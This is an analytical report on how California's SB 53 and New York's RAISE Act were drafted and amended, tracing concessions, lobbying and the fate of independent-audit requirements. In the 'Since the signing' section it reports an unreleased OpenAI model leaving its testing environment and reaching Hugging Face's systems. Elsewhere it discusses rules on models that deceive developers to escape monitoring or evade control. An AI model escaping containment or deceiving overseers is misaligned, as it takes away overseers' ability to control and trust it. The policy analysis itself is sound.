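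The committee's staff had traced the earlier revenue threshold of $100 million to Anthropic's July proposal, but no company is on record asking for $500 million. In August, OpenAI asked Newsom to spare smaller developers rules that larger companies could bear more easily. Wiener gave a similar reason at the September hearing, saying he did not want to put the same obligations on start-ups as on "a Google or a Meta or an OpenAI" (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). The final definition counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a large company can't escape the full duties by training its models in a small subsidiary.

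The July version of the bill placed no duties on companies below the threshold, but the signed law requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a short report when releasing it. MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* connects this requirement to Newsom's veto of SB 1047, in which he objected that the bill ignored smaller developers. The link between his objection and the clause is well documented, and he had the power to veto SB 53 too.

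The short report does little to meet his objection, however, because none of it is about catastrophic risk. It covers the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the committee's staff and the law firm Goodwin describe the civil penalties as applying only to large developers.

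### Incidents that count only if someone is hurt

The July text would have required developers to tell the state about any unauthorised access to a model's weights. The signed law requires a report only if the access leads to death or bodily injury. A thief may not use copied weights for months, so the state might not learn of the theft until after the damage. Developers also no longer have to report losing control of a model if this only destroys property. They must still report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, even if nobody is injured, but only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

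Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, had complained in a letter that companies might face investigation for what a model "might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". The letter was about the definition of catastrophic risk, but the amendments to the list of incidents addressed the same complaint.

Wiener also narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk. The July version covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final version covers cyberattacks only when the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, so it excludes attacks in which a criminal directs the model through each step. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, declines in share value, and information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

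The Chamber of Commerce's coalition, which opposed the bill, probably used the Working Group's report to get the exclusion for public information. In July it had cited the report's advice on marginal risk against the bill, and excluding information available elsewhere turns that advice into a rule.

Several smaller duties were also cut, without separate entries on the staff's list. Developers would have had to report the first time a model crossed one of their own capability thresholds, disclose whether they could shut a model down, and publish their reasons for releasing a dangerous model. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reprinted the sponsors' explanation of the last duty for the Senate's final vote, a week after that duty was removed from the bill.

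### Penalties and whistleblowers

The signed law lowered the top penalty by 90% but raised the maximum for the least serious violations a hundredfold. It replaced July's scale, which ran from $10,000 to $10 million, with a single limit of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity. A court would be unlikely to impose the maximum for a late document, but the Chamber of Commerce's coalition objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error".

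The coalition also lost a concession when the 30-day grace period for the least serious violations was dropped along with the scale. It was still asking for 60 days in September. It can't have asked for the cut from $10 million in its letter of 12 July, because the committee did not add that figure until 16 July. It probably welcomed the cut, but nothing shows that it proposed it.

The coalition argued that California law already protects employees who report illegal or unsafe practices, and that AI didn't need its own whistleblower rule. Wiener kept the rule but limited it to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who reports a danger rather than a violation of the law is protected only if the danger to public health or safety is "specific and substantial."

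The committee's staff pointed out that outside testers and auditors lost their protection along with other contractors. The July text had also banned contracts that would stop firms hired to assess catastrophic risk from telling the state what they found. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says that the signed law protects contractors, but the staff, describing the final text, wrote that the amendments had removed that protection. No one asked for this cut in a published letter. It directly hurt some safety advocates, such as METR, that test companies' models from outside.

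### From the Attorney General to the governor's agencies

Wiener told the September hearing that he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration", meaning Newsom's. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, testified that the last round of amendments came from negotiations with the administration and other interested parties. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) quotes Wiener thanking Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". Nobody has disputed that the talks took place, and Newsom's own staff published Wiener's thanks, though both men had reason to flatter the governor before he signed.

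None of these statements connects the administration with a particular clause, but one pattern in the amendments suggests its influence. Under the July version of the bill, the Attorney General, whom Californians elect separately from the governor, would have received incident reports and updated the definition of a large developer. The signed law instead involves two bodies in the governor's administration. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and the confidential summaries of internal-use assessments, and the Department of Technology advises on the definitions. The Attorney General keeps the power to sue and still receives whistleblowers' reports.

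The governor's office would have had an obvious interest in these changes, but there are other possible explanations. The committee's staff had already asked in July whether the Attorney General was the right official to respond to an emergency. Cost may also have been a factor, since the state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, estimated that the bill would require eight new staff and cost about $2 million a year, and said it could not absorb the cost. SB 1047's Frontier Model Division had been cut partly to save money.

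Removing the power to write regulations has a larger effect than changing where reports are sent. The Attorney General could have used it to widen or narrow the definition of a large developer without a new law. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes each year, and the legislature has to pass a bill to adopt them. However, the law kept the criteria copied from the Working Group, and the department has to consider them in its recommendations.

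The change to internal-use assessments was a compromise. Large developers no longer have to publish assessments of models they use internally. Instead, they send summaries to the emergency office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. Chamber of Progress had warned that criminals could exploit weaknesses disclosed in published reports, and the Working Group had also advised care with details of specific vulnerabilities. The coalition thanked Wiener for reducing the detail in the published documents but called the quarterly summaries unnecessary. The result was mixed for safety advocates, because the state still gets the information but independent researchers can't check it.

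The signed text of SB 53, California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025. The source of this ban on local rules is unknown. It fits the companies' general wish to avoid overlapping regulation, but nobody asks for it in the published letters.

### The clause on equivalent federal rules

The signed law lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents as an alternative way to comply, a provision with no counterpart in Wiener's July text. Any it designates must be at least as strict as California's own rules and aim to reduce catastrophic risk. The committee's staff discussed the provision under incident reporting and thought it might lead to a national standard for incident reports.

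OpenAI had asked for something similar but much broader. In a letter to Newsom on 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, its chief of global affairs asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had already agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate its models, so under its proposal it could have satisfied a state safety law without doing anything new.

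| OpenAI's request | The clause |
|---|---|
| Signing the EU code counts | No European route |
| A company's agreement with a federal agency counts | Only federal laws, regulations and guidance documents count |
| No test of strictness | Must be equivalent or stricter |
| Applies to the state's frontier-model requirements generally | Discussed by staff as a rule on incident reports |
| The company qualifies by signing | The emergency office decides whether to accept the rules |

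Based on the timing, OpenAI could have prompted the clause. Its letter came 25 days before the amendment and went to the governor, whose staff were negotiating with Wiener. Including guidance documents may also be a small concession, since the Center for AI Standards and Innovation publishes guidance and can't issue binding regulations. But the letter did not mention SB 53, and none of the letter's distinctive wording appears in the staff's description of the clause. No document shows what Newsom's office did with the letter.

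Others also had reasons to want a clause allowing a federal alternative. Anthropic told the committee that federal rules would be better than "a patchwork of state regulations", and Wiener said that ideally there would be a single federal rule. The sponsors had little reason to resist, because only rules as strict as California's can qualify. Letting developers comply through the EU code or a private agreement would have been a much larger concession, and OpenAI didn't get it. OpenAI therefore has the best-documented claim to the idea of a federal alternative, but a weak claim to the clause as written.

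### The casualty figure

One change went against the trend by making the law apply to smaller disasters. It lowered the casualty figure in the definition of catastrophic risk from 100 people to 50. The privacy committee made this change in July, without explaining it, so it was not part of the September bargain.

None of the published letters requests the change, which made the bill inconsistent with New York's RAISE Act. The lower number may have been meant to compensate for another change to the definition. Wiener's draft counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the final version counts only a single incident. A campaign of attacks that killed 150 people, but never more than 40 at once, would have met the old definition but not the new one. The lower number partly offsets this narrowing, but no one involved has given that as the reason, and it is unclear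 who proposed the figure.

### What surviving clauses can show

Legislators under pressure tend to drop clauses that nobody will fight for, so a clause's survival despite documented opposition is evidence that someone defended it. Its survival doesn't show who, and it may have been the bill's own author.

SB 53 lets companies black out trade secrets and security details in the documents they publish, but they have to describe what they removed and why. Chamber of Progress argued that even this description could reveal sensitive information, and the Chamber of Commerce's coalition repeated the objection in September. The duty to explain redactions survived almost unchanged. The sponsors probably wanted to keep it, since it stops companies from publishing a safety framework that is mostly blank, but no letter or testimony shows them arguing for it.

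Safety advocates defended the whistleblower clause, but that doesn't show that it would have been cut without them. The sponsors argued for it in April, the Working Group did so in June, and the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, praised it at the September hearing. Support from any one of them might have been enough to save it.

If safety advocates successfully defended any part of the bill, it was most likely the part of the definition about models that evade human control. Chamber of Progress singled this out as a "highly abstract" risk, and safety advocates worry about it more than most other groups do. Wiener could easily have traded the clause away if they had had no influence by September. But he shared their concern and had included similar dangers in SB 1047, so he may have needed no persuading.

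The Working Group had recommended independent evaluation and a way to update the thresholds, but Wiener dropped the audit and replaced the Attorney General's power to update the thresholds with yearly advice from another department. How much a clause would have changed what companies did was a better predictor of its survival than the Working Group's support. Anthropic wrote that the bill's requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, such as publishing safety frameworks and reports on new models, and those clauses survived. Independent audits and public assessments of internal models, which would have demanded more of the companies, were cut. This pattern suggests that industry did much to limit what could pass, regardless of who had written the clauses.

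Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action told the hearing that the amendments left CalCompute unchanged and that it had "nearly universal support". Because hardly anyone opposed the clause, we can infer almost nothing about its supporters' influence from its survival.

### How each side described the bargain

The sponsors never published a list of what they had conceded. Billen said that the amendments answered "good faith concerns about large developers", added duties for small ones and brought the bill closer to the Working Group's recommendations. The last claim is doubtful, because the amendments dropped the audit and raised the revenue threshold. Wiener called the disclosures "streamlined and simplified". Both men needed Newsom to sign the bill, which gave them a good reason to present concessions as improvements.

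The opponents were almost as reluctant to claim a victory. In its letter, the Chamber of Commerce's coalition acknowledged "meaningful improvements" but continued to oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it further. It wanted clearer limits on a developer's responsibility for models that others had modified, more protection for trade secrets, and more time to investigate incidents. The bill already partly met the last request by letting a developer amend its report after the 15-day deadline. The coalition probably understated its success, since lobbyists seeking further changes have little reason to publicize the ones they have won.

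Anthropic proposed its own transparency rules in July and endorsed the bill in September. *Anthropic Backs SB 53* (Ticong, 2025) reported the endorsement on 10 September, five days after the final amendments, but still gave the old maximum penalty of $10 million. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic contrasts the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and approves of the exemptions for smaller companies. It mostly praises features that were already in the July text and doesn't mention asking for any of the cuts, although the timing would fit a deal in which Wiener made cuts to win the endorsement.

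Other large developers stayed out of the public debate. The committee's list of supporters and opponents does not include OpenAI, Google or Meta, and trade associations argued against the bill. When the committee's vice-chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the large platforms had taken no position, Wiener said he couldn't speak for them. If those companies asked for particular changes in private, the legislative record would not show it.

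### Since the signing

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Apart from federal attempts to override state AI laws, the most notable pressure to change it has come from OpenAI. Willing (2026) reported on 24 August, in *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern*, that the company had suggested amending the act as part of a plan for compatible state laws. According to the blogger Alex Goryachev (2026), OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and testing, and wants stronger cybersecurity rules. He says the company cited an incident in July 2026, when one of its unreleased models left its testing environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

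After the September 2025 cuts, an escape like that would not meet the signed law's definition of a reportable loss of control if nobody was hurt. Under the July 2025 text, property damage would have been enough. OpenAI might still have had to report the escape if the model had deceived the company to get out. It is unclear whether California's legislators have acted on OpenAI's suggestion.

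## New York's RAISE Act: from the first bill to the amended law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, regulates the developers of frontier models. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, got it through the legislature in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after she and the two legislators had agreed to replace most of it with the text of California's SB 53. Encode, which supported the RAISE Act, had also sponsored SB 53, so it is hard to say whether safety advocates won or lost by the change.

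In New York, the governor can sign a bill as it passed, and in return legislators pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that rewrites it. The Assembly's version of the RAISE Act amendment, A9449, appeared on 6 January 2026, and the matching Senate bill, S8828, followed two days later (New York State Senate, 2026). According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the second chamber passed the amendment on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

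The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The June text was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March 2026. Hochul did not sign the amendment postponing that date until eight days later, so the stronger June text seems to have technically been in force for about a week.

### What the first bill took from SB 1047

Bores started from SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom had vetoed. MIT Technology Review saw his draft before he introduced it. Its article, which Government Technology reprinted as *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, quotes him as saying, "We focused a lot on what the feedback was for 1047." For example, he left out the disputed shutdown requirement.

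Bores introduced the bill on 5 March 2025. The text of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) confirms that it borrowed from SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). SB 1047 required a safety protocol to be specific enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain whether the requirements of the safety and security protocol have been followed", and the March bill repeats those words. Both bills also cover harm by an AI acting largely on its own, if a human who did the same would commit a crime requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". Bores changed little in that provision besides replacing California's "Penal Code" with New York's "penal law".

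Nathan Calvin said that Senator Wiener's office and SB 1047's three sponsors drafted the bill together. Safety advocates therefore helped write the text that Bores copied, but California's committees had revised it heavily by then, and nobody has said who wrote these two sentences. Some of the March bill's wording came from elsewhere. Its definitions of "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence model" match Biden's 2023 executive order almost word for word.

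Bores also made his own changes to SB 1047's harm thresholds. SB 1047 had set a minimum of $500 million in damage for some harms and left "mass casualties" undefined. His draft required 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The MIT Technology Review article that gives these figures dates from before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, since it quotes someone who refers to the coming presidential transition. Wiener added the same figures to SB 53 only on 27 February. If one office copied the figures from the other, California probably copied New York, but both may have taken them from a shared adviser.

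Another new clause covered "knowledge distillation", in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. SB 1047's definitions included models made by further training an existing one, but did not mention distillation. When Bores introduced the bill, MultiState noted that OpenAI had accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling ChatGPT. That accusation is a likely reason for the clause, but it is unclear whether Bores or someone outside his office came up with the clause.

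### Who else worked on the first bill

The RAISE Act has no equivalent of the "source" line in California's bill analyses, so the evidence about who helped Bores comes mostly from his own interviews.

Bores may not have needed much help with the technical clauses, since he has a master's degree in machine learning and worked for the software company Palantir and for start-ups before entering politics. Safety advocates also did not have to convince him that AI could be catastrophic. MultiState quotes him describing the bill as an attempt to "reduce the chance that AI, intentionally or unintentionally, kills us all".

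The outsiders Bores describes as commenting on drafts are companies and investors. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, published in October 2025, he recalled giving the leading AI companies an early draft about a year before and a second one in December 2024. He said some offered "very substantive engagement", while others, including Californian venture capital groups, declined to send "real red lines" and later paid for a campaign against the bill. Bores had an incentive to tell it this way, because the account makes him look reasonable and his opponents unreasonable. He didn't say which clauses the companies changed.

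Bores also told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the bill largely replicated promises the companies had made to the Biden administration and at the 2024 summit in Seoul. Calvin had said much the same about SB 1047. The promises explain why both bills require safety plans and testing, but the bills' shared wording shows that Bores's office worked from the California text.

Encode publicly supported the bill. On the day it passed, Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, said legislators were "proactively safeguarding New Yorkers from AI harms", but he didn't claim to have written any of it. Encode knew SB 1047 well as one of its sponsors, and Secure AI Project, like Encode, was a sponsor of SB 53. Both would have been obvious groups for Bores to consult, but it is unclear whether either sent him any text. The lobbying records that Transformer examined concern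 the bill's opponents, and records of contracts and fees wouldn't show who wrote a clause anyway.

The evidence that safety advocates shaped the March bill is therefore strong for the passages copied from SB 1047, because a participant has described how they were originally drafted. It is weak for everything else, including the distillation clause and the higher damage figure, for which no participant has given a comparable account.

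### How the bill shrank before it passed

In a memo with the March bill, Bores listed four things that AI companies "need to do": have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. By June, he had removed the third-party review and the protection for employees from the bill.

He amended the bill twice, on 16 May and 9 June, according to the legislative tracker Open States, and both houses passed it on 12 June. His office said the whistleblower section was removed because New York's labor law already covered most or all of the same conduct. The outside audit requirement was removed in the same period.

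Other changes made it harder to hold a company responsible. Under the March text, harm done by a person using a model counted against the developer if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely". The Assembly's June 2025 print required that those activities be a substantial factor in the harm, that the person's conduct be reasonably foreseeable, and that the developer could have prevented or mitigated it. The new test partly addressed an objection from the AI Alliance, an industry association whose members include IBM and Meta, which had argued in a letter to legislative leaders that developers could not foresee every harm. No participant has linked the letter to the amendment, so the only evidence of a connection is their similarity.

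Bores also replaced penalties of 5% and 15% of a developer's computing costs with fixed limits of $10 million and $30 million. The bill now covered distilled models only if making them had used more than $5 million of computing. A new section confined the bill to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". MultiState later suggested that this restriction could protect the law against claims that it interferes with commerce between states. The new section also partly addressed an objection in R Street Institute's coalition letter, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, that the bill would make New York a national regulator.

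At least one amendment instead added a requirement that developers test whether a model could "evade the control of its large developer or user". SB 53 uses nearly the same phrase in its definition of catastrophic risk. The two offices were drafting at the same time, so the similar wording suggests they were reading each other's texts or talking to the same people.

The June bill was already a compromise, but it still banned releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 never included such a ban.

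### The campaign against the bill

Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, an industry group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in New York in 2025. State records showed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000. One was for "hyperlocal activation services", including recruiting people to "champion responsible AI". The network had also spent more than $100,000 on online advertising since the start of June.

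| Advertising by the American Innovators Network | Amount | Times shown |
|---|---|---|
| Google, since late June | Almost $60,000 | More than 6 million |
| Facebook, June to early August | $57,000 to almost $70,000 | About 2 million |

Some of the Facebook advertisements supplied a form letter to send to the governor. Not all of the $300,000 was spent opposing the RAISE Act, because the contracts covered lobbying across the state and some of the advertising concerned other bills. But the figure covers only one group's spending, and others opposed the bill too. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, two technology trade groups, asked Hochul to veto it. The AI Alliance warned in a statement of "a de facto ban" on large open-source models.

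The sponsors put the total much higher. In a 2025 New York State Senate press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, they said lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent "millions" trying to kill or weaken the bill. They gave no breakdown, and politicians who have just won a fight have reason to make the opposition sound strong.

Transformer gives no spending figure for the bill's supporters, who included labor groups, start-ups, investors and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. It cites a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the legislation. In August, Gounardes (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, argued in *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* that the companies that had just signed the EU's code of practice had shown they could comply with such rules.

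Bores was also under pressure as a candidate for Congress. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state AI laws of this kind, had announced in November that it would campaign against him. The fund called the earlier version of his bill "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic" (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). He still kept negotiating for terms stricter than California's.

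### Hochul's proposal to use California's text

The legislature sent the bill to Hochul on 9 December, almost six months after passing it. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), she opened negotiations with a complete rewrite that copied California's SB 53 almost verbatim, and treated it as her best offer. The sponsors refused at first. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if she couldn't substitute the California text.

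None of these accounts names a company or lobbyist who asked her for that text. Bores came closest when he told City & State that "some in industry" had claimed SB 53 was "the ceiling on AI safety". Gounardes complained that technology companies and investors were trying to "literally write their own AI safety laws". Both men were describing their opponents, and neither said he had seen a request to the governor. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final law, and both said similar rules in two large states were good for AI policy. The companies' statements are evidence of what they preferred, but were made after the deal.

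Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, write that observers widely saw the change as a concession to the technology industry. They think Hochul probably chose SB 53's approach because it looked less likely to provoke a backlash from companies. Singer co-wrote the expert report that SB 53's drafters relied on, so he was not a neutral judge of the two bills, but he had little reason to present New York's adoption of SB 53's approach as a favour to industry.

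Hochul gave some public explanation, though they also write that she gave none. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum she issued with her signature, in which she objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Her complaint had some basis, because the June bill relied on phrases such as "unreasonable risk" and "appropriate safeguards". Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society had told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable". SB 53 mostly avoids this problem by requiring companies to describe their precautions and then follow the description.

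But the lower fines and narrower coverage fit better with a wish to satisfy companies, or to give them the same rules in both states, than with a wish for specificity. A fine of up to $10 million is no vaguer than one of up to $1 million, and a threshold based on spending is no vaguer than one based on revenue. In her signing statement, Hochul stressed the shared rules, praising "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". She signed a week after Trump issued an order against state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted, so she also had a political reason to show that states could agree.

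### The three texts compared

| Subject | RAISE bill, June 2025 | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | As in SB 53 |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in computing costs | No separate rule | No separate rule |
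| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with published risk assessments | As in SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Describes protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
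| Theft of a model that hurts nobody | Reportable if it shows an increased risk | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Highest fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblowers | No section | Protects employees who work on safety risks | No section |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general and the state's emergency services division | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
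| Registration and fees | None | None | Both, for large developers |

The change in who is covered may matter more than the fines. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, founded by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, which earns no revenue but is thought to be training large models. The June bill could have imposed its full duties on the company. Under either signed law, it would have only the lighter duties of a small frontier developer until its revenue passed $500 million. City & State made the same point about Chinese companies, which tend to have lower revenue.

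The California text made the amended act stronger than the June bill in some respects. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers below the revenue threshold must publish short reports and disclose incidents. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 51.

### How much of the final wording is California's

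The legislative findings, in which legislators explain why they are acting, show how directly New York's drafters copied from SB 53. In that law, formally the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the California Legislature first finds that California leads the world in AI "through companies large and small" and through its "remarkable public and private universities". New York's first finding makes the same claim about New York. In the second, New York's legislators express the hope that AI will improve "wildfire forecasting and prevention", a less obvious concern there than in California. Both sentences, which open New York's act, date back to the findings of SB 1047, an earlier bill that never became law.

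New York kept ten of SB 53's sixteen findings. It left out those that praise California's Working Group, stress whistleblower protection, or express concern about burdening smaller companies. Of the amended act's sixteen definitions, twelve come from SB 53 almost unchanged. Three others only identify the new office, its department and the department's head. The last, which defines "person", came from SB 1047 by way of the June bill.

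A cross-reference also shows that the drafters copied from SB 53. SB 53's transparency section contains the duty to send summaries of internal risks to the state. New York moved that duty to its reporting section, but its clause keeping the summaries confidential still refers to the transparency section.

New York's own additions are mostly about enforcement. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on large developers, will administer the law. Every two years, each large developer must file a statement that identifies its contacts and, if it is privately held, anyone who owns 5% or more of it. Operating without a current statement can cost $1,000 a day. These clauses resemble the rules for banks and insurers, which the department already supervises. The office can also write regulations and consider new reporting requirements, whereas California's Department of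 Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes.

It is unclear who proposed the office. Gounardes presented it as a victory, but Bores had chosen not to create a new agency in his first draft, and the department reports to the governor. The June bill would have sent incident reports to the attorney general, whom New Yorkers elect separately. The new office is only required to "consider" passing them on. California had also moved its reports from the attorney general to the governor's administration in the last weeks before passage, so Hochul may have wanted the change for the same reasons as Newsom, or may have been adapting his state's text.

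Smaller additions also give the state more control. A developer in California can choose any reasonable schedule for submitting internal risk summaries, while in New York the office must agree to the schedule. The words "in detail" and "handles" in the rule on safety plans could help the attorney general challenge a vague document. City & State lists them among the changes legislators won.

The New York Law Journal (2025) argued that the new law "does not advance substantively further" than SB 53. That understates the power to write regulations, which could make the two laws quite different in a few years. The same article credits the governor with letting companies argue that somebody else was responsible for a harm, but the June bill already contained a clause allowing that defence.

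### The 72-hour rule

The 72-hour deadline is the best-known difference between New York's and California's laws, though it did not originate in New York. The sponsors put it in their press release, and City & State called it a "significant reversal" of Hochul's proposal, which had used California's 15-day deadline.

SB 1047 required developers to report an incident within 72 hours of learning of it or reasonably believing it had occurred, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech. Bores's March bill had the same deadline and the same two triggers. He kept them in June and got them back in December, except that the first trigger is now the developer determining that an incident has occurred. Wiener's office had meanwhile adopted a 15-day deadline for SB 53. The 72-hour deadline is now the clearest difference between New York's law and California's, though it came from California's earlier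 bill.

The rule also prompted the 24-hour deadline for emergencies in California's SB 53. New York then copied that deadline along with the rest of SB 53, so the amended act contains both the deadline and the original rule.

The amendments weakened the RAISE Act's incident reporting by narrowing the definition of an incident. The June bill covered stolen model weights, unauthorised use, failed controls and a model acting without a user's request, as long as the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act adopted SB 53's list, under which stolen weights or a loss of control count only if somebody is hurt or killed. The second reporting trigger is the same in both versions: a reasonable belief that an incident "has occurred". The June text did not require companies to report threats they believed to be imminent, although City & State says it did.

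The sponsors preserved the June bill's three-day deadline for reporting to the state, but the amended act applies it to far fewer events. For example, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a model that could help design a biological weapon, the June bill would have required the developer to report the theft within three days. Under the amended act, the developer wouldn't have to report it unless somebody was hurt.

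### Who gets the credit for copied text

A supporter of the safety groups could reasonably count the amended act as their success. The framework clause passed from SB 1047, which two of SB 53's three sponsors had helped draft, to SB 53 and then into New York law. The 72-hour rule came more directly from SB 1047. Hochul's rewrite also added a duty to report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The June bill lacked this clause, and safety advocates had particular reason to want it, but the only link between them and its wording is a textual match.

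SB 53 may also have saved the RAISE Act from a veto. Insiders told Transformer in October that an outright veto was unlikely, especially now that California had acted. Newsom had vetoed the bill that Bores based his on, and Hochul might have done the same without a signed law to copy. If so, the groups that helped pass SB 53 deserve some credit for New York having a law.

The outcome can be seen as a defeat because Hochul had a stronger bill on her desk, supported by Encode and both houses of the legislature, and insisted on a weaker one. The amended law dropped the ban on dangerous releases and the broader list of incidents, and it cut the top fine for repeated violations by 90%. SB 53 gave her a respectable alternative. Without it, she might have had to bargain over the June bill clause by clause, and the sponsors might have kept more of their bill.

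By copying SB 53, New York also adopted two concessions that companies had won in California, the $500 million revenue threshold and the narrower list of reportable incidents. Both were among Wiener's late changes to SB 53.

Whether the amended act was a success for safety advocates depends on what it is compared with. It gives them more than no law would have, and somewhat more than Hochul's opening offer, but less than the June bill. In a study that matched texts, the act would count as a second success for the people who drafted SB 1047 and SB 53. It would count as a loss in a study of preference attainment that took the June bill as the advocates' goal.

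Wording shared with SB 53 is weak evidence of who had influence in Albany in December 2025, since the text would look the same whether Hochul admired SB 53 or merely wanted to quiet its critics. The reported negotiations are better evidence. In them, Hochul preferred the weaker text, probably in part because industry did, and two legislators got some of their own terms back. City & State credits those gains to the legislators and doesn't describe any safety group as taking part in the talks.

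## The independent audit requirement from SB 1047 to the laws of 2026

An independent audit is a check by an outside body on whether a developer follows its own safety framework or the law. Legislators in California and New York proposed requiring such audits in three bills in 2024 and 2025, but neither state enacted the requirement. Earlier versions of both states' bills included it, but the California text that Hochul used to replace the RAISE Act did not. Illinois enacted the requirement in July 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had both testified in favour of the bill.

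The audit requirement was added, removed and restored on known dates, so each change can be compared with who was asking for audits at the time.

### What an auditor would check

None of these texts requires an auditor to certify that a model is safe. Under the Illinois law, the auditor examines the company's compliance, although Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as mandating "safety audits of frontier AI models". *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, more accurately says that the audits confirm whether companies comply with their own standards.

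| Text | What the auditor would check | Who could do it | Start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text, August 2024 | The developer's main safety duties and its internal controls | A third party following best practices and state regulations | January 2026 | Vetoed |
| RAISE bill, first version, March 2025 | The developer's duties under the act | A third party | With the rest of the act | Removed before passage |
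| SB 53, July 2025 | Whether the developer substantially followed its own safety protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to tell | An independent auditor with experts in corporate compliance and AI safety | January 2030 | Removed before passage |
| Illinois HB 4705, 2026 | The same two questions, plus redactions and misleading statements | A "reputable" auditor with the same two kinds of expert | 2027 | Overtaken by SB 315 |
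| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | The duties on frameworks, public reports and truthful statements, and internal controls | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | January 2028 | Signed in July 2026 |

The audit in SB 1047 would have been much more demanding than the one in Illinois. SB 1047 required reasonable care and banned unreasonably risky releases, so its auditor would have had to judge whether a company's precautions were good enough. Illinois, like SB 53, only requires a company to describe its approach and follow it. A company could pass the audit every year by following a weak framework.

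### California's privacy committee and its reasons

A June 2024 amendment to SB 1047 made audits compulsory. It came while the bill was before the Assembly's privacy committee, after the Future of Life Institute had asked for stronger auditing. The final version of the bill changed the start date for audits from 2028 to 2026.

Bores included an audit requirement in his first RAISE bill but removed it before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025. A month later, the same California committee added an audit requirement to SB 53. According to the committee's July analysis, Wiener agreed to the change, and the two main reasons for it were the Working Group's report and the passage of the RAISE Act.

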